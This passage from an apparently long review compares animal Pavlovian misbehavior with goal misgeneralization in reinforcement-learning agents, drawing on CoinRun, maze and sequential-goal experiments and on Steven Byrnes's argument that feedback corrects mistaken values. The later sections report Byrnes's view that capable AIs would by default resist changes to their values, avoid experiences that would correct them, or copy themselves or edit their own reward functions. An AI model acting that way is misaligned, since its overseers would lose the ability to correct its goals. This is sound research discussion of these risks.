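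The simulated pigeons lose almost half of the available food when ω is 0.9, and they do not improve. When ω is 0.2, they soon stop pecking except for some exploratory pecks. Lesaint and colleagues use the high setting for most of the birds in the 1969 experiments and the low one for P19 and for the birds that Sanabria and colleagues studied.

When the simulation includes a second, harmless key, both keys light up before food, but only pecks at the harmful key are followed by no food. Each peck at the harmful key therefore lowers its value, and the simulated pigeon gradually shifts to the harmless one. If the experimenter swaps the keys' roles, the newly harmless key becomes the more valuable one within a few trials, and the pigeon switches to pecking it. The model needed no new settings to produce these results.

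The simulation also reproduces a result from a third kind of key, which stayed lit all the time. Real pigeons pecked this key when it was the only one, but largely ignored it when another key lit up just before food. In the simulation, the constant key loses value between trials, so it can attract pecks only when no other key competes with it. This success is less impressive than the one with the harmless key, because the researchers chose how much value the constant key would lose.

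Lesaint and colleagues say that if their model combined two standard learning systems in the same way, both would end up favoring the best policy and the misbehavior would disappear. This may be the model's most informative feature, because it means that adding a second learner is not enough to produce misbehavior. One of the two systems must also be unable to represent the difference between standing at the key and pecking it. A system that learns the values of things has this limitation, because it cannot record that the same key is good to wait beside and bad to touch.

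This limitation produces pecking only with a further assumption. Lesaint and colleagues stipulate that an action directed at the key gets a bonus from the key's value, and that refraining from pecking gets none. They base this on human experiments that suggest a bias towards acting over holding back. This assumption plays the same role as the label on pecking in the model of Dayan and colleagues. In the newer model, Lesaint and colleagues did not have to specify which key the bird would peck, but they still had to build in the rule that a key's value makes pecking it more likely.

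The model predicts that covering the food hopper with a door between trials should reduce the harmful pecking, because the hopper would keep more of its value while the key is lit and attract the pigeon more. This would be easy to test, and a theory that treats pecking as a reflex to the light would not obviously predict it. Lesaint and colleagues also discuss four squirrel monkeys that Gamzu and Schwam put on an omission schedule. Only one kept pressing the key even though this lost it food, and only in the early sessions, although the monkeys went on turning towards the key and sometimes approached it without touching it. The model can fit these results with a suitable weight. They also fit a simpler explanation, that pressing a key resembles how a pigeon eats but not how a monkey does.

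### One learning rule is enough

Critics of the two-controller view can point out that misbehavior does not require two kinds of learning. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* describes networks that change their connections by the same rule in Pavlovian and instrumental training. Each network has one output for the response that earns the reward and another for an unnecessary, species-typical response, such as a pig's rooting. The networks first received a reward paired with their surroundings. They then had to activate the reward-earning output to at least 0.5 to get the reward, which now also came with cues from a token.

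All of the networks produced the unnecessary response, and it interfered with the useful one to different degrees. The three designs differed only in how the two outputs were connected:

| Reward the network stood for | Effect of the Pavlovian output on the instrumental output | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Inhibits it | Most |
| Water | Excites it | Intermediate |
| Sexual mate | No connection | Least |

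The model therefore still needs a second set of responses, though not a second learning rule. Its designer added an output for the unnecessary response, made reward drive it, and chose how it would affect the useful output. The interference with food is unsurprising because one output directly suppresses the other in that network. The result for water is more interesting because the connection was supposed to help the useful response, yet that response suffered more than it did in the network with no connection.

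An even simpler model, with only a single associative rule and a fixed link from value to pecking, also produces misbehavior. The simulated bird learns the value of the light by the ordinary error-correcting rule and pecks more the higher that value is. It has no action values. This is the model of Dayan and colleagues with ω set to 1, and it pecks on 76% of omission trials.

A bird with ω = 1 would have pecked equally at the red and white keys in Schwartz and Williams's experiment, because both predicted grain about equally well. The real pigeons favored the key they could peck without losing grain, so they must also learn something about the consequences of their pecks, which suggests an ω below 1.

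The dispute over learning rules matters less than it may seem, because Dayan and colleagues also use just one rule. Their estimates v, qN and qG all move towards the latest reward by a fraction of the error, but they differ in which trials they average over and how they affect behavior. In all of these models, predicted reward promotes a particular response, and the consequences of that response cannot remove this effect. A trained network could in principle acquire such an effect without a designer building it in, but these models do not show that happening.

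### Machines with a Pavlovian component

Some engineers have added such a path on purpose, because it can speed up learning or make it safer. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, simulate four agents that search a building for a radio beacon. The building is a 24-by-36 grid with walls, doorways and areas without GPS. The designers treat doorways as good cues because they often lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon. They treat the areas without GPS as bad cues because an agent there is less sure of where it is.

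The agents have three learning components. One learns action values by trial and error, and another plans by replaying remembered moves. The Pavlovian component learns the value of each location. When an agent chooses its next move, this value counts in favor of moves into a doorway and against moves into an area without GPS:

score of a move = action value ± β × location value

All other moves get only their action value. The designers chose which moves get a bonus or a penalty, just as Dayan and colleagues chose pecking.

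The benefit of the Pavlovian component is faster learning. Over 40 simulated runs, the full system settled into a stable policy after about 200 episodes, sooner than any version with a part removed. Agents without the Pavlovian component also found the beacon, but their routes ran along the edges of the areas without GPS, while agents with it stayed well away from those areas. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, which describes an earlier version of the project, reports similar results over 60 runs. Agents with both Pavlovian and instrumental learning became competent much earlier than agents with instrumental learning alone, whose results also varied more from run to run.

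As it learns, the system adjusts the weight it gives to the planner and the trial-and-error learner, relying more on whichever has made good predictions more often. With the Pavlovian component switched on, it ended up relying less on the planner, apparently because the agents wandered into fewer confusing places and their trial-and-error values became more accurate. But β, the weight on the Pavlovian component, stays at 1 throughout, so an agent has no way to reduce the influence of misleading cues.

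These experiments could not show whether that matters, because they contain no misleading cues. Shan and colleagues assume that the agents have already learned which cues are valid. They also make the cues part of the reward: an agent gains 8 points for entering a doorway from an area without a line of sight and loses 8 for entering an area without GPS. An agent that goes through a doorway is therefore gaining reward rather than giving it up.

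A suitable test would remove the points for doorways and cancel the reward for finding the beacon whenever an agent entered a particular doorway. The equations give some idea of what would happen. In a simple choice between entering and waiting, a β of 1 is equivalent to an ω of one half, the most a fully decisive agent can have without misbehaving. The agents choose almost decisively by the end of training, so with a β of 1 they would probably lose little. With a β of 4, equivalent to an ω of 0.8, they would keep going through the doorway most of the time.

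### Learning to be less afraid

Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, uses a Pavlovian component to keep a learning agent out of danger. An ordinary agent adds up rewards and punishments, so it may accept a great deal of early damage for the sake of later gains. A robot or an animal may not survive that long. Mahajan therefore adds a system that learns only from punishments and makes the agent more likely to withdraw:

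score of a withdrawal = (1 − ω) × action value + ω × expected punishment

score of any other action = (1 − ω) × action value

Expected punishment is a positive number here, so a more dangerous place gives a stronger push to withdraw. Later rewards cannot lower the expected punishment, because the system does not use them.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the main simulations, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 1 point and loses 0.1 points on some squares. Among agents with a fixed weight ω, those with higher weights, up to 0.5, suffered less pain but took more steps. An agent with a weight of 0.9 did badly on both measures, because it struggled to find the goal and kept getting hurt as it wandered.

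In a T-shaped maze, the bias also reduced the agents' reward. The left arm held 0.1 points and the right arm 1 point, but an agent lost at least 0.5 points on even the safest path to the right. Allowing for the delay, the right arm was still slightly better. An agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often, while agents with a strong fixed bias avoided the right arm and hardly learned the value of the reward there. This falls short of the pigeon's misbehavior because the danger was real and an agent that stays away from a reward does not experience losing it.

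To fix this, the designers let ω depend on how uncertain the agent is. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and ω is this average multiplied by a constant, up to a maximum of 1. Early in training, the errors are large, so ω is high and the agent is cautious. As its predictions improve, ω falls and the agent becomes less cautious. In the first grid, this agent was nearly as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than zero because one move in ten went astray at random, which made some prediction errors unavoidable. In another simulation, the goal moved halfway through training. The agent with a variable ω found the new location, while an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 kept behaving as it had before.

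The comparison makes the flexible agent look somewhat better than it is. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment, so their results show that good settings exist, but not that an agent would find them unaided. They also identified which moves count as withdrawal by first training an agent in the same grid with only the punishments present, whereas evolution cannot fit an animal's reflexes to one particular maze.

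Mahajan and colleagues also looked for a flexible weight in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch a jellyfish or pull back, and the wrong choice usually led to a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference during the first half of the experiment. A model in which ω varied with uncertainty fitted the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed ω. Simpler measures of bias, taken directly from the choices and reaction times, showed no statistically significant effect. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so its influence is hard to separate from that of practice.

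Mahajan does not claim that a separate fear system is necessary, and accepts that an ordinary agent giving extra weight to punishments might behave similarly. If so, cautious behavior in a trained agent is weak evidence that it has anything like a second controller.

A simulated pigeon on an omission schedule would eventually stop pecking if it used this rule to adjust ω. Once it had learned that waiting always brings grain and pecking never does, its action values would be exact, its errors would vanish, and ω, the Pavlovian weight, would fall to zero. Real pigeons that kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials cannot have been using this rule, at least not with errors in their action values. They might instead have been tracking errors in what they expected from the light. A bird that pecks on half of the trials gets grain on the other half, so predictions based on the light alone are off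 by 0.5 on average. Its own pecking would then create the uncertainty that keeps ω high. The same safety mechanism could therefore stop Pavlovian misbehavior or sustain it, depending on which errors the designer chose to measure.

One simulation in the thesis comes closer than the others to a conflict between a built-in response and its consequences. Mahajan based it on a theory of chronic pain in which people who fear movement stay still, although moving would relieve their pain. The agent starts in the middle of a painful grid with the goal at the left-hand end, and it can stay where it is as well as make its usual moves. Its fear promotes staying put, which brings more pain.

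An agent with a constant, strong fear often failed to reach the goal within the limit of 100 steps, and it accumulated more pain than an agent with no fear system. It was still learning, and the way out was available on every step. The agent whose fear depended on uncertainty overcame it and reached the goal. This is quite close to the pigeon's situation, but it is harder to generalize from because the cue predicts pain instead of reward. Dayan and colleagues point out that animals almost always approach signs of food, whereas a threat may make them flee, freeze or fight. They mention squirrel monkeys that bit their restraining leash more when the experimenters punished them for biting it. Whether a machine could make that mistake depends on whether it is built to fight back or only to withdraw.

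## The view that trained agents come to value what merely accompanied reward

An agent can learn to approach something useless even without a built-in urge to approach it. If the thing was always present when reward came, ordinary learning cannot distinguish it from what the reward depends on, and so can give it value or form a habit of approaching it.

In the model of Dayan and colleagues, the pigeon pecked even though it valued everything correctly. On this broader view, the agent misbehaves because of what it has learned, so any trained agent could have this problem and could use all of its skills to pursue the wrong thing.

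Langosco di Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for an agent to come to value a proxy that merely accompanied reward. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations, and the proxy must track the reward during training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will value the proxy. They think this is more likely when the proxy is easier to learn than the real goal or appears more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

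### Agents that ran past the coin

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) describes experiments with modified versions of Procgen, a suite of simple video games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. After training with the coin always next to a wall at the right end, the agent usually ran past coins placed elsewhere, though it still dodged enemies and obstacles.

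An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. The researchers estimated how many by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin seems to have had a little influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a separate paper from DeepMind, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

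When Langosco di Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further. In the DeepMind version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Saying that an agent "pursues" the end of the level describes its behavior, and Langosco di Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for such descriptions. The test compares two explanations of a route: an agent heading for some goal, and a device that only reacts to the square in front of it. In a small grid world, they constructed routes that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the probability of a goal-directed agent under the test was 99.99%. For routes that wandered at random until they hit a memorized path, it was 7%. The test doesn't require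 the agent to have any internal representation of a goal.

The same researchers trained another agent, shown on screen as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In a variation, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, so the corner no longer predicted its position perfectly. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

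In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent had to choose between the original reward's shape and its color. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it could reach the gem only by going through the line.

Later work casts doubt on the conclusion that the agent had come to value yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained more than 1,000 agents. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of these agents chose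 the line, while others still chose the gem.

The proposed explanation is that the agents found the yellow line by its red or green component. An image reaches an agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one alone. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line, but it can detect a yellow gem. The grid an agent relied on varied with the random seed, which set its starting weights and training levels. The choice of grid is only a partial explanation, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

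A human label such as "yellow" may not describe what an agent responds to, and two copies of an agent that do equally well in training can respond to different things. This weakens any claim about which proxies agents tend to learn, but not the claim that they learn proxies.

In the last game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is itself useful. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, but it needs a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This mostly delayed its reward, much as rooting at coins delayed food for the Brelands' pigs. But the game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally missed reward because it spent the rest of an episode trying to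 reach these pictures while chests remained unopened.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar agent that was rewarded for collecting apples but never for picking up shields, which protected it against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not keep collecting shields.

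### A critic that valued the wall

The CoinRun agent had both an actor and a critic, so the researchers could investigate whether a mistaken value was causing its mistaken behavior. They showed the critic 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. A map of which pixels affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

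Like a pigeon's lit key, the wall seemed to have taken on the value of the reward it accompanied. If that value attracted the agent, the agent should stay at the wall even when it could pass through. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it ran straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

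The actor and the critic could disagree because the critic's values help to train the actor, but the actor does not copy them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the critic to a measuring instrument and stresses that it is not a second agent. In training, moving right led to the coin, so the actor learned to move right. The critic learned to predict how soon the agent would reach the coin, and the wall was an excellent sign that this would happen soon. Each episode ended at the coin, so neither was trained on the far side of the wall, and nothing had forced them to agree about it.

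The critic was not wrong during training, when the wall predicted the coin perfectly. Its estimates became misleading only after the researchers moved the coin, when it was no longer training the actor. Errors in the critic therefore cannot explain the actor's habit. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could acquire such a habit even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

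Some later evidence suggests that actors and critics tend to learn different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic had separate networks with agents whose actor and critic shared one. With separate networks, the critic's representation held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. This is consistent with the critic learning landmarks and the actor learning something more general. But it can only partly explain the CoinRun result, because the actor and critic there shared most of their network and still diverged.

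Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic affects which experiences an agent collects during training, so critics do influence behavior. But the permeable wall shows that an agent need not be drawn to a place it has learned to value highly. The broader view holds for CoinRun only if it is modified to say that the agent learned a misdirected policy alongside a misplaced value. The experiment did not include an agent with no separate actor, which would simply move to wherever its learned values were highest. Such an agent might well have stopped at the wall.

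### Proxies that survive some losses

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few counterexamples may not be enough to remove a proxy. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner on 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce either. More generally, they prove that if the levels that penalize the proxy are no more common than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as good enough, though training won't necessarily produce one.

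Experiments in three small maze games varied the share of training levels that penalized following a proxy. In one game the cheese usually lay in the corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with keys as the proxy. The corner and the keys remained effective proxies until about 10% of training levels penalized them, while the dish stopped being one at 1%. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game. A method that selects the levels on which the agent falls furthest short removed the corner proxy when only 1% of the original levels penalized it.

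These agents come closer to the pigeons than the CoinRun agent does, because they kept pursuing the proxy while they were still learning, even though it sometimes lost them reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese on just under 10% of levels loses up to a tenth of its reward, which is close to the most that the pigeons studied by Sanabria and colleagues could have lost. But the mouse's persistence is much less puzzling, because going to the corner earned it the cheese on all the other levels, whereas a peck on an omission schedule never earns anything.

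### Old goals in new tasks

In all of these experiments, the proxy and the real goal were present together. An agent trained in several stages can also acquire a misleading value, because something that earned reward in one stage may earn nothing in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 agents in small mazes.

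Each maze contained a goal object with one of three colors (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each red or black object as a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. The other 190 agents also had a distractor, an object worth no points, in at least one stage.

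After training the agents, the researchers put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that no agent had been trained to pursue, and ran each pair 100 times. They then scored each object for each agent with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although their training had not required this.

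Shape influenced the agents' preferences more than color overall. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. Agents in the yellow-line maze preferred color instead, which is another reason not to generalize about which proxies agents learn.

Brown and Young looked for effects of training history in the 108 agents without distractors. Agents kept their old values, so one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents trained on more kinds of features also pursued more kinds of objects. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's value grew, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than usual. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

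The agents kept the old values even though they had learned the new task. Their reward often dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not drop at all, because the new goal shared a feature that the agent was already pursuing. The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the random seed alone can reverse a preference, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than any single example.

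### How an old value blocks a new one

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It leaves out the 4.8 million parameters of the real network and keeps ten weights, one per feature. It then works out how training would change those weights if they alone determined which object the agent chose. Without a distractor, training on a goal to completion changes the weights by this formula:

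w = w₀ + [(T − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here w₀ and w are the weights before and after training on a goal, and φ has a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The matrix S describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and how much it confuses one with another. T is the value at which further training stops raising the goal's value. The model adjusts the weights by just enough to raise the goal's value to T.

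In the simplest case, all features are equally strong and the agent never confuses them, so S is the identity matrix and drops out. An object's value is the sum of its two features' weights, and any shortfall is split equally between them. Suppose all weights start at zero, and the agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| | Cross | Red | Black | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
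|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | T/2 | T/2 | 0 | T | T/2 |
| After training on the black cross | 3T/4 | T/2 | T/4 | 5T/4 | T |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth T/2 because it is a cross. The remaining T/2 is split equally, so cross and black each gain T/4. Black ends up with half the value it would have had from training only on the black cross. Red keeps its T/2 because no red object appears in the second stage. The agent therefore values the red cross, which no longer earns anything, more than the black cross it has just learned to pursue.

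The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of Pavlovian learning that helped inspire Brown and Young, would give exactly these values if T were the size of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rule as temporal-difference learning without future rewards. Rescorla and Wagner proposed it partly to explain blocking, which Kamin had demonstrated in 1969 by adding a light to a noise that already predicted the outcome.

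Blocking is only partial in the maze example because the cross shape carries half of the red cross's value. Blocking also depends on correcting errors rather than just counting pairings. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares the two kinds of rule. With a learning rate of 0.2 and eight trials in each phase, an error-correcting rule gives the added cue a value of about 0.08 if the animal has already learned about the first cue, and 0.49 if it has not. A rule that strengthens a cue each time reward accompanies it gives the same value in both cases. An error-correcting rule therefore credits whatever is present while reward is still partly unexpected, rather than everything that accompanies reward, which favors features that the agent met early.

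The strength of a feature matters as well. *PALMS* (2026) reports simulations in which a more noticeable new cue suffers less from blocking. Brown and Young's model accounts for this with S, and their fitted version makes the cross more than five times as strong as black. With those strengths, and values still starting from zero, the red cross in the example is worth 1.27T, slightly more than the 1.25T in the simple version, while the black cross is worth T. Black itself is worth only about 0.06T, so the agent would place little value on the one feature that distinguishes its current goal from its old one.

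The real agents matched the model in some respects. They kept old values, strengthened repeated ones and acquired new ones less readily. Brown and Young also compared the full model with versions that lacked part of the training history. In the table, a mismatch of zero would be a perfect fit, and random guessing scores 0.368.

| Version of the model | Mismatch with agents' choices | Preferred object correctly predicted |
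|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Ignores the first stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so the agents clearly carry old values into new tasks, but ignoring the order of the stages barely changes the predictions. In the simple example, a model without order would value the red cross and the black cross equally, so the table gives little support for the prediction that the agent prefers the earlier one. Some other evidence does support it. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change an agent's preferences considerably, and agents that met crosses second often valued them much less. The full model also did better than the version without order (0.185 against 0.202) when Brown and Young fitted both to agents with one goal and used them to predict agents with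 two.

The comparison with Pavlovian learning is also limited because the two models define value differently. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a value is a prediction that stops growing when it matches the reward, whereas in Brown and Young's model it is a tendency to go to an object, which stops growing once the agent goes there reliably enough. Brown and Young inferred these tendencies from the agents' choices, which the actor makes, and did not examine the critics. As the CoinRun results showed, a critic's values might be quite different.

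### When the wrong object is present in training

The red cross keeps its high value in the example partly because it is absent while the agent learns to pursue the black cross, so the agent never discovers that going to the red cross earns nothing. The agents with distractors could go to the wrong object during training, and they lost 0.1 points for every wasted step.

A distractor adds a second term to the model's update. The weights now change in proportion to:

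(1 − P_goal) × goal features − P_distractor × distractor features

P_goal and P_distractor are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. This again treats all features as equally strong. The more often the agent goes to the distractor, the more the update lowers the value of the distractor's features.

Suppose the red cross, the old goal, remains in the maze as a distractor while the agent trains on the black cross. With Brown and Young's fitted value of T, about 1.43, the agent at first goes to the red cross 58% of the time and to the black cross 28%. The first update raises the weight on black, lowers the weight on red and barely changes the weight on cross, since both objects are crosses. If training continues until the weights settle, the old goal's presence reverses the agent's preference, leaving the black cross with a value of about 1.8T and the red cross with about 0.5T.

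The distractor experiments are consistent with this calculation but do not test it directly. A model fitted only to agents without distractors predicted the choices of agents with distractors with a mismatch of 0.154, almost as well as the full model fitted the whole set. The formula that lowers a distractor's value therefore works reasonably well for agents it was not fitted to. But Brown and Young measured persistence only in agents without distractors, so they do not show how much of an object's old value remains when the object is present but useless.

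Even in the model, the red cross keeps some of its old value. As the agent stops going to the red cross, P_distractor shrinks, and so does the pressure to lower the cross's value. An agent later tested in a maze with only a red cross might still go to it. Training would not remove this tendency because it would no longer reduce the agent's reward during training.

### What agents that have stopped learning can show

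Most of these failures appeared in agents whose weights were fixed, including the CoinRun agent, the key collector, and Brown and Young's agents when they chose between objects. Such tests show that agents acquire proxies, but not that the proxies would persist if the agents kept learning.

The case that most resembles the pigeons' behavior comes from Shah and colleagues. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, earning points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop.

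Because the agent's weights were fixed here too, its apparent persistence despite losses isn't comparable to that of a pigeon on an omission schedule, which can learn from every lost portion of grain. The agent could adapt only by using what it observed within the episode, and training had never taught it to do that with an unreliable partner, because every partner in training had followed the right order. A comparable CoinRun test would have to leave the coin in the middle of the level and let the agent go on training.

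## The view that continuing feedback corrects mistaken values

If the CoinRun agent had kept training with the coin in the middle of the level, its mistake would have begun to reduce its reward. The critic assigned a high value to being near the far wall, so every arrival there without a coin would have lowered that value. The agent would also have had successes to learn from. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that a crude program that only moves and jumps to the right hits randomly placed coins by accident in 55.5% of levels.

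Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns in roughly the way brains do, argued in 2025 that most goal misgeneralization corrects itself. An agent with mistaken values will sometimes overvalue a new action or plan, so it will try it. It will then get less reward than it predicted, and this error will lower the value it assigns to that action or plan. The situation is then no longer new, and the agent no longer makes that particular mistake about it. Byrnes compares this to a depressed jazz lover who puts on some jazz, finds that it gives her no pleasure, and turns it off.

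The argument assumes that the agent keeps learning while it acts and that it explores well. Byrnes accepts that learning algorithms can get stuck, but he has in mind future agents capable enough to do original science or run companies. He thinks a chess program that learns early on that losing its queen is bad could still discover a good queen sacrifice.

He makes two exceptions. An agent may take an irreversible action, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, before an update corrects its values. It may also deliberately avoid the experiences that would change those values.

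A commenter replied that Byrnes was considering only slightly new situations, and that in some very new ones no corrective reward ever comes. For example, a person may conclude that all sentient minds matter, or only those of flesh and blood. Humans' innate rewards do not penalize either conclusion, so experience will not show which is mistaken. The commenter added that people will eventually be unable to judge whether an advanced AI's solutions are good. Byrnes agreed that nobody can write a reward function reliable enough to evaluate them. His argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that affect the reward, such as pecking on an omission schedule.

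### An ordinary agent on the pigeon's schedule

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state and mostly chooses the action with the highest value. If each trial has a single choice, it amounts to the model of Dayan and colleagues without the built-in response.

Suppose pecking has always earned grain, so its value is 1, and the agent has never tried waiting, so its value is still 0. The experimenter then reverses the rule. With a learning rate of 0.2 and μ = 5, the agent's first losses have the following effect.

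| Pecks that have lost grain | Value of pecking | Chance of waiting on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 37% |

On average, the agent makes about seven losing pecks before it first waits. Waiting then earns grain, so the value of waiting starts to rise while the value of pecking keeps falling. Eventually the value of waiting is close to 1 and the value of pecking is close to 0, and the agent waits on about 99% of trials. The remaining pecks are random.

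An agent that faces the omission rule from the start learns even faster, because it has nothing to unlearn. Both values start at zero, so at first it is equally likely to peck or wait. Its first wait raises the chance of waiting to 73%, and its third raises it to 92%. By contrast, some of the 1969 pigeons were still pecking after 1,000 trials.

This is the sharpest contrast between ordinary agents and pigeons. Grain now follows the light on 99% of trials, so the light's value ends up at about 0.99 and the agent hasn't lost interest in it. The agent has only learned which action loses the grain. According to Dayan and colleagues, a pigeon with a high enough Pavlovian weight learns this too but keeps pecking.

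### Mistakes that an agent does not test

Feedback corrects values that are too high more reliably than values that are too low, because an agent tries what it overvalues but avoids what it undervalues, and so may never discover that a low value was wrong.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between a left lever that always gives 0.5 points and a right lever that usually gives 1. The first time it presses the right lever, it happens to lose 5 points, so at a learning rate of 0.2 the lever's learned value drops from 0 to −1. Once it has learned the value of the left lever, an agent with μ = 5 will try the right one only about once in 1,800 choices. The next try will probably give 1 point and raise the learned value to −0.6, after which the agent will try the right lever about once in 250 choices. Recovery is very slow at first and then speeds up, but an agent that always picks the lever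 with the higher learned value never recovers.

Byrnes's jazz lover could get stuck in the same way. He supposes that after a disappointing evening she probably won't bother with jazz again. If her depression lifts, she might well enjoy jazz, but she won't find out because the earlier correction led her to stop listening. Mahajan's fearful agents had a similar problem with the better arm of the maze.

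An agent with foresight can avoid experiences on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of avoiding cigarettes himself because he might enjoy them and get addicted. An AI could likewise avoid situations that would change what it wants. For its programmers, this is good if its present values are good and bad if they need correcting.

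Byrnes expects capable AIs to resist changes to their values by default, because someone working towards a distant goal has reason to protect their motivation to reach it. He gives the example of a person in the middle of a long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. But he does not think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires as they get older.

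The pigeon does not fit any of these cases. It repeatedly takes the action that deprives it of grain, so it has many chances to learn from the loss.

### When experience fails to correct a value

The simplest obstacle is that the agent has stopped learning, like the CoinRun agent, whose weights are fixed. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses language-model agents that keep learning after release. One possible benefit is that developers could quickly retrain an agent when it misgeneralizes in a new situation. The essay adds that methods for teaching new skills may not work as well for correcting values.

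An agent may also lose reward too rarely for the loss to matter much in training. Some of the maze agents trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept following a proxy while they were still learning, until about one in ten training levels penalized it. Each missed piece of cheese may have lowered the value the agent assigned to the corner, as follows from Byrnes's argument, but on most levels going to the corner earned reward and raised that value again.

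Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, analyzed a different difficulty, which arises with long chains of predictions. They call the process Byrnes describes "corrective feedback" and show that it works when reward follows an action directly. An overvalued action attracts the agent, the agent receives its true reward, and the estimate improves. An omission schedule is close to this ideal case, because the grain comes within seconds or not at all.

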